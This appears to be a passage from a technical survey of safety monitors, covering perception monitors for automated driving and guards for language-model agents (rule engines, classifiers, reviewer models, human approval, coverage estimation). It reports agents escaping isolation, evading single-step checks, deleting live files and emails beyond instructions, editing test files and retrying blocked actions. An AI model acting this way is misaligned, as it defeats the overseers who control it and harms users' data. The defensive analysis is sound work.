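Safety Gain and Residual Hazard always add up to the hazard the network creates on its own, which is the same for every monitor tested on the same cases.

The simplest scoring deducts one safety point when the network is wrong and the monitor raises no alert, and one mission point when the network is right but the monitor raises an alert. The table compares three monitors on the 1,000 images in the fog example: the fog detector, a monitor that catches 60 errors and rejects 90 correct answers, and one that raises alerts on a random 15% of the images.

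| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect fog detector | 40 | 45 | 60 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.060 |
| Error detector | 60 | 25 | 90 | 0.060 | 0.025 | 0.090 |
| Random alerts | 13 | 72 | 137 | 0.013 | 0.072 | 0.137 |

Comparing monitors with random alerts is good practice, because some real monitors do no better. In one experiment, Guerin and colleagues trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and altered the brightness of the test images. One monitor used the activations of the classifier's third layer, and the other used compressed images from an auto-encoder. The activation monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.074, a Residual Hazard of 0.251 and an Availability Cost of 0.154. These figures imply that it rejected 23% of both the wrong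 and the right answers, as random alerts would. The auto-encoder monitor was only a little better, rejecting 57% of the wrong answers and 45% of the right ones. Guerin and colleagues built these monitors to demonstrate the measures and did not try to optimize them.

Counting every error equally can be misleading. Guerin and colleagues note that mistaking a 30 sign for a 20 sign is much less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a 30 sign. Suppose only five of the 85 errors in the fog example could cause an accident, and the error detector catches two of them. If only those five count, its Safety Gain is 0.002 and its Residual Hazard is 0.003, so most of the danger remains even though the detector caught 71% of all 85 errors.

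The measures can also change a great deal when researchers score the whole system. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an object detector and emergency braking, and a pedestrian who stepped out between parked cars. In 53 simulations, they added faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car when the image had too little contrast or when the detector's boxes appeared implausibly. It scored well frame by frame, with a Safety Gain of 0.187, a Residual Hazard of 0.060 and an Availability Cost of 0.065. Without the monitor, accidents happened in about eight of the simulations (15%). The monitor prevented only half of these accidents and reduced the car's driving time by 80%.

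The loss of driving time is so large because a single false alarm ended a drive that could otherwise last up to 220 frames. If false alarms occurred at random in 6.5% of frames, the first would come after about 15 frames on average. A persistence filter would reduce these stops but would also delay braking for a real pedestrian.

False alarms can reduce safety. In another test, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. It removed about 80% of the hazard when each site was assessed separately, but only about a third when the assessment was based on where the drone finally landed. When the monitor rejected a safe site and no other was available, the drone had to open its parachute wherever it was.

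### A fuzzy monitor on driving data

Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor with human-readable rules based on driving conditions such as weather, road type, time of day, brightness and contrast. To train it, they ran an object detector on thousands of images of real driving scenes from the BDD100k dataset and recorded where the detector missed an object. The learning algorithm grouped images with similar conditions and produced one rule for each group.

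The rules are fuzzy, meaning that an image can belong to a group to some degree. If an image's conditions are at a distance d from the centre of a group with spread s, its degree of membership is

1 / (1 + d²/s²)

so it is 1 at the centre, 0.5 at a distance of one spread and 0.2 at two. The algorithm found ten groups and linked two of them to unreliable detection. One consisted of dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights, and the other of overcast city streets by day. Salvi and colleagues excluded both from the operational design domain, which left 87% of the images they had kept for testing. They then compared the monitor with four alternatives, first counting every missed object and then only hazardous misses, in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead.

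| Monitor | Safety Gain, all misses | Availability Cost, all misses | Safety Gain, hazardous misses | Availability Cost, hazardous misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.032 |

Salvi and colleagues' fuzzy monitor had by far the lowest Availability Cost, but it also had the lowest Safety Gain in both comparisons and caught no hazardous misses. These results support their conclusion that the monitor kept the system available, but not their conclusion that it increased safety more than the alternatives. On hazardous misses, it did no better than a monitor that never raised an alert, which would have had no Availability Cost.

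They attribute the low gain to the restricted domain, which left little danger for a monitor to remove. But the detector still missed objects in about 40% of the images, and the fuzzy monitor caught roughly one in 24 of these misses. When the monitor raised an alert, the detector was wrong 55% of the time, so the alerts were somewhat informative but rare. The figures correspond to only about 13 hazardous misses, too few to rank the monitors with confidence. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should also add up to the same total for every monitor, but when all misses are counted, the published totals range from 0.40 to 0.47, which suggests that the comparisons did not all use the same cases. The readable rules may be more useful for deciding where a car should operate than for catching errors while it drives.

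### Perception Simplex

A guard can also detect obstacles itself, without predicting when the network will be wrong. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the Simplex design to perception in this way. The paper reviews four fatal crashes involving automated driving that had public investigation reports. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash barrier. In the fourth, the Uber crash, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian.

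Their safety layer therefore detects obstacles without classifying them. If each obstacle occupies an area of ground, the car only has to avoid these areas, and it can do that without identifying the obstacles or separating one from the next.

The safety layer groups laser measurements into obstacles with a conventional geometric algorithm. Its advantage over a network is that engineers can prove which obstacles it will detect. An obstacle of height y at a distance x is certain to be detected if

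y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the laser and the algorithm's settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. The algorithm is then certain to detect an obstacle half a metre tall within 40 metres. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car can stop within that distance from 17.7 metres per second (64 kilometres an hour). If it must also stop for obstacles 30 centimetres tall, the guaranteed range falls to 20 metres and the speed limit to 11.9 metres per second (43 kilometres an hour).

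While the car drives, the safety layer compares the obstacles it detects with those the main system detects. If the network has missed one that the car could hit, the safety layer brakes to a full stop. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. It doesn't cover a pedestrian walking into the road, which is one of the most common reasons to want such a system.

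### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex can stop a car for an obstacle beside its lane because the safety layer has no information about lanes. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these stops by letting the two layers exchange information.

When the safety layer finds a dangerous command, it first sends the positions of the missed obstacles to the main system and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the same verified check, the safety layer accepts it. Otherwise, the safety layer brakes. This exchange can't weaken the guarantee as long as the check is correct and braking is still possible when the new plan arrives.

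Passing information from the main system to the safety layer is riskier, because the safety layer then relies on a learned component. Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use the main system's lane detection, so that it brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores other obstacles. They allow it to use a learned function only if that function neither feeds the network's obstacle detector nor depends on it. If the safety layer shared the obstacle detector's input processing, a single fault there could cause both to fail.

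They also compare what happens when lane detection and the network's obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault leads to an unsafe command, f₂ the same probability for the missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault also misleads the safety layer. The probability of an unsafe command is

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer
- f₁ with Perception Simplex
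- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.5 and f₃ is 0.4, these are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.36. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal and exclude it from the guarantee, since a car with faulty lane detection is already in danger.

That defence is weaker than it looks. Suppose the network misses a parked car directly ahead and also draws the lane boundary a metre too far to one side, so that the parked car appears to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, but Synergistic Simplex would only release the accelerator. Both functions use the same sensors, so a single cause could produce both faults. For example, low sun on a wet road might hide both the parked car and the lane markings.

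The researchers tested the use of lane detection in the CARLA simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the main system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each system drove each scenario ten times.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle close to the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 collisions | 10 routes completed |
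| Perception Simplex | No collisions, no routes completed | 1 route completed |
| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions, no routes completed | 7 routes completed |

No system hit the obstacle close to the lane, so stopping for it was needless, and the exchange of information prevented most of those stops. The routes took about 15 seconds with either safety layer, compared with 10.5 seconds with the network alone. The driving network in CARLA could not accept constraints on its plan, so the researchers tested replanning in another simulator, nuPlan. There, the car got past the obstacle and completed its route in 29 of 39 runs.

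These results are good evidence that shared information can make a cautious guard less disruptive. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers assumed that lane detection was always correct and so never tested lane detection faults, which the new design is more vulnerable to. The researchers also have not yet tested both exchanges together in one car.

### Dividing the operational design domain

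Engineers can also rely less on learned perception by limiting what they claim for it. Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into small parts, called micro-ODDs, each with its own evidence, because a single average for the whole domain can hide a dangerous part.

Suppose a shuttle bus spends 70% of its time in dry daylight, 20% on dry roads at night and 10% in rain at night. Its network misses 2 pedestrians in 100,000 in the first condition, 20 in the second and 300 in the third. If the bus meets pedestrians at the same rate in all three, the network misses about 35 in 100,000 on average, and most of the misses happen in rain at night. If the bus stops running in those conditions, the average falls to 6 in 100,000. The operator could instead run the bus at walking pace in rain at night, or rely on a laser rather than the network then.

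Ferreira and colleagues suggest a similar approach to monitors. A miss is dangerous only at certain speeds and distances, so a monitor built for those situations might work better than one built for the whole domain. They knew of no perception monitor built this way.

Dividing the domain also leaves less test evidence for each part. If a network detects every pedestrian in 3,000 independent tests, engineers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If they spread the same tests evenly over 100 parts, each part gets only 30, and even with no misses they can be 95% confident only that the miss rate in that part is below about 1 in 10. They therefore need many more tests or fewer, larger parts.

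The bus also has to recognise which part it is in. A clock and a rain sensor are enough for this example, but other boundaries are harder to define. Salvi and colleagues' written specification excludes dark city streets by giving the brightness, contrast and clearness of one typical image. Hardly any other image will match all three numbers exactly, so someone still has to decide how close a match must be. The researchers acknowledge that a single example may not represent its group well.

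Their safety case also shows how much evidence each part needs. They multiplied the miss rate in each of the eight remaining groups by how often its conditions occurred, and added the results. Assuming a stopped car every 500 metres and a crash after every hazardous miss, they calculated a crash rate of 5.1 in 10,000 frames, or about 18 an hour at ten frames a second. This rate is deliberately pessimistic, because a crash in their scenario takes 14 missed frames in a row. To claim a much lower rate, they would need to measure how often misses occur in long runs, which they can't do with single photographs.

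## Checking the actions of language-model agents

A car's safety layer can brake for an obstacle without identifying it, because the car should not hit anything. Guards for software agents rarely have a rule that simple. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing actions one at a time. It acts through tool calls, structured requests to other programs to do things such as run a command, change a record or send an email. The surrounding software carries out each call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action.

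Output interception suits this arrangement, because a guard can hold a tool call just as it can hold a speed command. There is also more time for checking, because a change to a database can usually be delayed for a few seconds. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, report median delays of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds for a panel of models that reviews an agent's changes to a company's servers. The factory robot from the earlier examples would travel between 14 and 41 metres in that time at full speed.

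### What does not carry over from machines

Harm is harder to define for software. In an example from He and Yu, an agent must keep a database's disks less than 80% full. It finds a backup disk at 95% and deletes the contents of a folder named "active", wrongly assuming that the name refers to backups still being prepared. The folder holds the only current restore points. The command is valid, the agent has permission to run it, and it would be routine in another folder. No measurement distinguishes the harmful deletion from a routine one the way a laser distance measurement distinguishes a dangerous speed from a safe one.

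Whether an action is allowed can also depend on facts outside the call. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may issue a refund while an employee's delegation is active but may not make the identical call after the employee has withdrawn the delegation.

Stopping an agent partway through a task may also be unsafe. Suppose an agent is converting 40,000 phone numbers to a new format and a guard stops it after 25,000. The database now contains two formats, and any program that expects only one of them may fail. Database transactions partly solve this problem by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the guard stops the agent before the transaction is complete, the database discards the changes made so far. But a transaction can't undo an email or a payment that the agent has already sent.

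### Permissions and isolation

Suppose a company with 200,000 customers uses an agent to handle support tickets. The agent looks up customers, corrects their details, merges duplicate records and closes accounts. The company can give the agent a login that can read and edit customer records but cannot delete tables, open the backups or change its own permissions. It can also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with its own files and little or no internet access.

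These limits have no detection rate because they are not detectors. If they work, they stop every call outside the boundary and none inside it, so an agent allowed to edit phone numbers can still enter the wrong number in every record.

Users also tend to loosen the limits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of this programming agent had written rules that let some commands run without their approval. Many of these rules covered programs that can run almost anything.

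TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case in which a developer told a coding agent to work only on copies of his files. The test folder contained 614 links to his live folders. When the agent cleaned up the test folder, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in less than two minutes, along with the stored history that could have restored them. If the agent's login had lacked write access to the live folders, the same mistake would have done no harm.

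Isolation failed in several of the incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026. Google, Meta and Anthropic each traced unauthorised access to real computer systems to misconfigured test environments that were still connected to the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. OpenAI's agents worked around existing restrictions, and in July about 700 of them took part in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. OpenAI conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have triggered an earlier response.

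### Fixed rules on tool calls

Fixed rules are ordinary code that tests each call before it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing them. Each rule names an event, one or more conditions and a response. The event can be an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings or the end of its task. The conditions are short functions that return true or false, and the rule applies only if all of them return true. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a fixed action, or tell the model about the problem so it can plan again.

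Suppose a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. AgentSpec pauses any transfer the agent proposes and applies a rule that asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not on a list of verified family members. A payment to the son goes through, but a payment to a colleague called Bob waits for the user's confirmation. The rule does not check the amount, so the agent could send the son $10,000 by mistake. To prevent that, someone has to anticipate the mistake and write a second rule.

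Wang and colleagues tested their rules on a coding agent with 25 kinds of risky request, 30 of each. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. In two categories, the agent's programs did not contain the requested flaw. Without these categories the rate is 91%, which matches the published "over 90%". The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the test measures how well rules catch risks that the rule writers already know about.

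In a simulated household, AgentSpec stopped a robot from completing any of the hazardous tasks. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Some rules depend on lists. For example, the robot may pour water only onto objects listed as safe to wet, so it will refuse to water a new kind of plant until someone adds that plant to the list.

Other systems use similar rules to enforce company policies. *NOMOS* (2026) automatically turns written policies into rules, using a fixed vocabulary of 34 conditions. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent cannot satisfy a condition just by claiming it is true. Each confirmation works once, and if a change fails, the agent needs a new confirmation to try again. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) enforces rules about the order of tool calls. For instance, the customer-database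 agent might have to verify a caller's identity before opening a record. If the model cannot produce a call that obeys the rules within a set number of attempts, the software returns an error.

A rule in an agent's instructions gives much weaker protection than one enforced by code. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent started deleting emails after the instruction apparently dropped out of the model's working memory while the software was condensing them.

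*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared written instructions with an enforced gate for coding agents. Agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs without the gate and in none with it, although the gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. The study's own analysis was inconclusive, so these counts are only suggestive. In one run the gate refused an agent seven times, and a guard should alert someone to repeated attempts like these.

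### Classifiers

Most fixed rules would have allowed the deletion of the live backups, because the mistake was about what a folder name meant. A classifier trained to label each proposed action as acceptable or not can take such meanings into account.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system for checking an agent's actions. Auto mode lets Claude Code work without asking the user to approve each action. Actions that only read information and edits to files inside the project folder run immediately. All other actions go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. The second stage examines only the actions that the first has flagged, and reasons about them before answering.

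On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reduced this to 0.4%, or from about 850 false alarms to 40. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not authorised it to overwrite the change's history.

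The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the classifier's decision and keeps out hostile instructions hidden in files or web pages. But it also removes useful evidence. If the customer-database agent tries to close account 48213, a classifier built this way can't tell whether that number came from a search for the right customer.

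In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "my stale job" when several similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (20%). Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% miss rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they placed permitted and forbidden targets as close together as possible. But ambiguous requests are common in customer support, so the company should test its own guard on them.

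More than a third of the actions in this test never reached the classifier, because they were edits to project files. Some of those files held live operational data, so editing them had the same effect as running a command. A robot's motor controller usually has one command input, so a guard there covers everything the planner does, but software often has several ways to get the same result. The guard for the customer-database agent therefore belongs at the database itself, which every change must reach.

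A classifier trained to recognise harmful content is a poor substitute for one trained on permissions, because an unauthorised refund, for example, contains no offensive or dangerous text. In tests by Jing and colleagues, the content-safety model Qwen3Guard allowed 72 of 80 forbidden operations. Such a classifier is more useful for checking the wording of emails to customers.

Classifiers must also handle prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. Simon Willison, a programmer who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, asked for more independent confirmation. The result is also weak evidence about the classifier, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode.

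### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer model receives the proposed action, the policy and the supporting evidence, and decides whether the policy permits the action. It differs from a classifier only in degree, since the second stage of Anthropic's classifier also reasons before it answers.

Jing and colleagues gave several models 1,215 requests whose correct answers came from conventional access-control software. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, was right on 99.1% of them. It approved one request that should have been refused and refused ten that should have been approved. When the researchers required a second model to approve each request as well, the pair blocked the one bad approval but refused another 171 requests that should have been approved. For a company, that could mean delaying help to 171 customers to prevent one mistake, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious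 the mistake is.

The study also found that a reviewer can look safe because a fault makes it block most operations, lawful or not. In one test, a smaller model had to return its findings in a set format, and the software treated any answer it could not read as a refusal. All 80 forbidden operations were blocked, but 58 of them only because the answer was unreadable. The same problem helped to block 70 of the 80 lawful operations. With the correct format enforced, 71 lawful operations went through and all the forbidden ones were still blocked. Because the number of blocked attacks did not change, that number alone would not have revealed the fault.

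He and Yu use a panel of reviewers based on different models and give them different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, some of which have a veto. On their own test scenarios, unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% with a single reviewer to 0.3% with the panel. These figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, the kind on which auto mode did badly. Even if three reviewers made independent mistakes and all had to approve, they would let through 0.6% of unsafe actions (0.185 cubed), and language models tend to share mistakes, which would raise that figure. Other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on the 0.3% figure.

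### Reviewing whole sequences

All of these layers can approve every step of a harmful sequence. Even if a rule limits each call to 20 records, the customer-database agent can overwrite all 200,000 phone numbers one at a time. A counter that adds up the changes over the last hour would catch this. Other harmful sequences can't be caught by a simple total, so a model has to read the whole record of the agent's work.

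OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this gap in the company's own use of a model built to work alone for long periods. In one case the model was told to share its results only on an internal channel, but it got around its isolation and published them. In another it sought other systems' private solutions to a problem through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this behaviour, and its checks on single actions could not detect what a series of steps was leading to.

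OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the entire sequence and can halt the session until the user has looked at it. It then replayed some of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. However, it did not publish a detection or false-alarm rate, and the model may not have repeated its earlier behaviour in the replays.

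Reviewing a session after it ends is easier, but it can only limit the damage. IT Brief UK reports that another OpenAI system reviews the work of internal coding agents within 30 minutes of their finishing. It covered tens of millions of sessions in five months, and no real session triggered the highest severity level. The system's detection rate is unknown, so this could mean that serious events are very rare or that the system misses them. Damage can also occur well before the review, as in the incident described in Mallett (2026), *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, which took nine seconds.

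### Human approval

Asking a person to approve each risky action can be a weak safeguard. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission requests they receive. In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks, and one permission request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

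The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison. Still, the effect is large, and the decline with repetition is plausible.

Under these conditions, human review added little to the classifier. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

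Approval can also fail because a user gives it once for everything. In September 2026 Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer the reviewer's pickup address. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that he had chosen the "Always" setting for a permission but expected the agent to ask him about offers. The approval layer worked as designed, but he had misunderstood the permission, and Meta promised to make the prompt clearer.

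### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the customer-database agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day and one call in 10,000 is harmful. A guard detects 95% of harmful calls and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. In five days the agent makes 10,000 calls, and the guard flags

0.95 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 101

of them. On average, only about one of the 101 is harmful. At three minutes each, checking the alerts takes an hour a day, and the reviewer finds a real problem about once a week. This is close to the conditions in which Anthropic's testers stopped paying attention.

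Reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection, because there is at most one more harmful call to find. With the rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode (83% detection and 0.4% false alarms), the guard would flag about 41 calls, and on average still fewer than one would be harmful. For half of the alerts to be real at 95% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,500. A second guard with the same rates could achieve roughly this if it checked only the calls the first had flagged and made independent mistakes. But both guards will probably flag an unusual, harmless bulk update.

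A larger share of the guard's alerts is correct when harmful behaviour is common. SmarterArticles reports an October 2026 study in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of test runs. If the same guard checked 10,000 such runs, it would flag about 1,905, and 96% of those alerts would be correct. Test sets usually contain many bad cases, so the share of correct alerts in a test does not predict the share in use.

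False alarms are less disruptive when no person has to deal with them. Auto mode returns a refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. But the agent can also make repeated attempts at a harmful plan. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. Auto mode therefore stops after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, and asks the user what to do.

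### Answers that a program can check

Some outputs can be checked without a model or a person. A proof written in a formal language is the clearest case. A proof checker, which can be a fairly short program, tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. It doesn't matter how the model found the proof or how unreliable the model is. The remaining weakness is that a valid proof of the wrong statement also passes.

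Tests of code give weaker evidence, since they cover only some inputs. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 13% chance of passing 200 random tests (0.99²⁰⁰). One such program passed in the coding-agent experiment described earlier.

The agent must also not be able to change the tests that the guard uses. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Claude Code edited test files in 177 of 180 steps. Programmers often add tests as they work, so these edits are not suspicious in themselves, but the guard needs a separate set of tests that the agent can neither read nor edit.

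Physical limits make checking easier. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) describes a system for engineering work in which learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks each important action against hard limits, and validated simulation software makes the final decision. For airflow around unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the system raised the share of simulations that converged (settled on a stable answer) from under 1% to 74%. A program can detect the other 26%, but it cannot detect a wrongly entered airspeed from convergence alone.

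The customer database has checks of this kind too. When the agent merges two duplicate records, the software can make the change inside a transaction and confirm that the number of customers has fallen by exactly one, that the number of orders and the total of all balances are unchanged, and that every order still belongs to an existing customer. If any check fails, the database discards the merge. All four checks pass if the agent merges the records of two different people with the same name, so the company must also be able to undo a merge later.

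### Setting up the database agent

A company can sort an agent's actions by how much they affect and whether they can be undone. An action that passes takes effect at once. A staged action first goes into a holding area, where software checks it and can still cancel it.

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record of the customer who sent the ticket | Passes, with a limit on records per hour | Changes nothing, but reading every record would be a privacy breach |
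| Correct one phone number | Passes, and the database keeps the old value | Affects one record and is easy to undo |
| Merge two duplicate records | Staged until the consistency checks pass, with both originals kept | May join two different people |
| Close an account | Staged for 30 days, with the account hidden but intact | The customer can object |
| Reformat 40,000 phone numbers | Staged on a copy, then needs approval | A small mistake would affect many customers |
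| Erase a customer's data permanently | Needs approval | Cannot be undone |
| Email more than ten customers | Needs approval | Cannot be recalled |
| Delete backups or change the agent's permissions | Impossible with the agent's login | The agent never needs to do this |

If 1,980 of the 2,000 daily calls pass, 15 are staged and five need approval, the reviewer has five decisions a day instead of 20 alerts that are nearly all false. There is some evidence that people take such decisions more seriously. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command, although many of those rejections may have nothing to do with safety.

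Suppose a customer called Maria Lopez writes, "Please close my old accounts." The agent finds three accounts in that name and asks to close all of them, but one belongs to someone else. The agent's login allows it to close all three, and a classifier that doesn't receive search results can't notice the mistake. A fixed rule can catch it by requiring the email address on each account to match the verified address on the ticket. Two accounts match and go into the holding area. The rule blocks the third, and the agent leaves that part of the ticket for an employee.

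If the two women are mother and daughter and share an email address, the rule lets all three closures through. The company can still restore the daughter's account if she notices within 30 days that it has disappeared. After that, an employee has to approve the permanent erasure, and should see the original ticket and each account's recent activity, not just a list of account numbers. The approval should cover only those accounts in the state the employee saw. If one of them receives an order before the erasure runs, the software should cancel the erasure and ask for approval again.

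## Estimating the risk that remains

Even a well-designed guard will let some dangerous actions through. Before a system enters service, an assessor has to estimate how often these will cause accidents and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The estimate usually relies on the guard's coverage, the share of dangerous situations created by the main system that the guard resolves safely.

### Why coverage does not belong to the guard alone

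The tempting calculation is

accident rate = rate of dangerous situations × (1 − coverage)

If a controller creates 1,000 dangerous situations in a million hours and the guard's coverage is 94%, the remaining 6% lead to 60 accidents. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, explain that this calculation is appealing because an assessor can measure the rate of dangerous situations and the guard's coverage separately, which takes much less testing than measuring the accident rate directly. The coverage figure would also seem to stay valid when developers retrain the controller, so the assessor would only have to measure the rate of dangerous situations again.

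Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, argue that a guard's coverage can be defined only for a specified main system. Any guard handles some mistakes better than others, so its coverage depends on which mistakes the main system makes and how often it makes each one.

Suppose the factory robot's guard prevents 99% of collisions with obstacles on the floor, where its laser scans, but only 50% of those with overhanging obstacles, such as the raised forks of a lift truck. The table shows a million hours of operation before and after the developers retrain the controller.

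| Controller | Dangerous situations with floor-level obstacles | Dangerous situations with overhanging obstacles | Accidents | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 900 | 100 | 59 | 94.1% |
| After retraining | 100 | 150 | 76 | 69.6% |

The retrained controller creates a quarter as many dangerous situations, yet the robot has more accidents. Most of the improvement was in situations the guard could already handle. An assessor who reused the old coverage of 94.1% would predict about 15 accidents instead of 76.

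Coverage can fall even when the robot has fewer accidents. If retraining had left the overhanging obstacles at 100, coverage would still have dropped to 74.5%, but the robot would have had 51 accidents, fewer than before. The harm comes from the 50 new situations. Popov and Strigini conclude that a change to one component is certain to help only if it corrects some mistakes and introduces no new ones. A programmer who repairs one line of code may be able to show this, but developers who retrain a network usually can't, because retraining can change weights throughout the network.

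Even if the controller stays the same, the formula can also go wrong when the assessor measures coverage separately for each set of conditions and then averages the results. Suppose a robot works half the time by day and half at night. Its controller fails on 0.1% of demands by day and 0.9% at night, and the guard catches 99% of the failures by day and 59% at night. The average failure rate is 0.5% and the average coverage is 79%, so the formula predicts an accident on 0.105% of demands. The true figure is 0.185%, because most of the failures happen at night, when the guard is weakest. Popov and Strigini show that the error equals the covariance between the controller's failure rate and the guard's coverage. Since the covariance can be positive or negative, the formula doesn't give a reliable upper or lower limit.

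This problem disappears if a guard catches every mistake. Popov and Strigini call a checker complete if its specification covers every wrong output and rejects no correct ones. Reversing a calculation and comparing the result with the original input can be such a check, and it can miss an error only if the check itself contains a mistake. Most safety bags are partial, because their designers know from the start that the rules don't cover some dangers.

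### A driving network at five stages of training

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. A single neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, drove the car. The researchers saved it at five stages of training and compared the five versions. Each version had the same guard, which used conventional software to compare consecutive laser scans so that it could track obstacles and estimate their relative speed. The guard braked if the car was getting too close to an obstacle to stop in time.

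The tests covered 2,400 scenarios. The researchers used 150 starting points, each with a route through 15 randomly chosen places. They combined each route with four levels of traffic, from 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians to 30 vehicles and 60 pedestrians, and with four random variations at each level.

Each controller first drove every scenario without the guard until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed each recorded run with the guard on. They logged every alert but let the guard brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, and they counted earlier alerts as false alarms. If the guard could have braked at any time, a false alarm might have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the same danger, so the researchers could not have told whether the guard would have prevented that crash.

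The table averages the results over the four traffic levels.

| Controller | Crashes per km without the guard | Coverage | Crashes per km with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least training) | 0.96 | 73% | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.206 |
| 5 (most training) | 0.42 | 58% | 0.174 |

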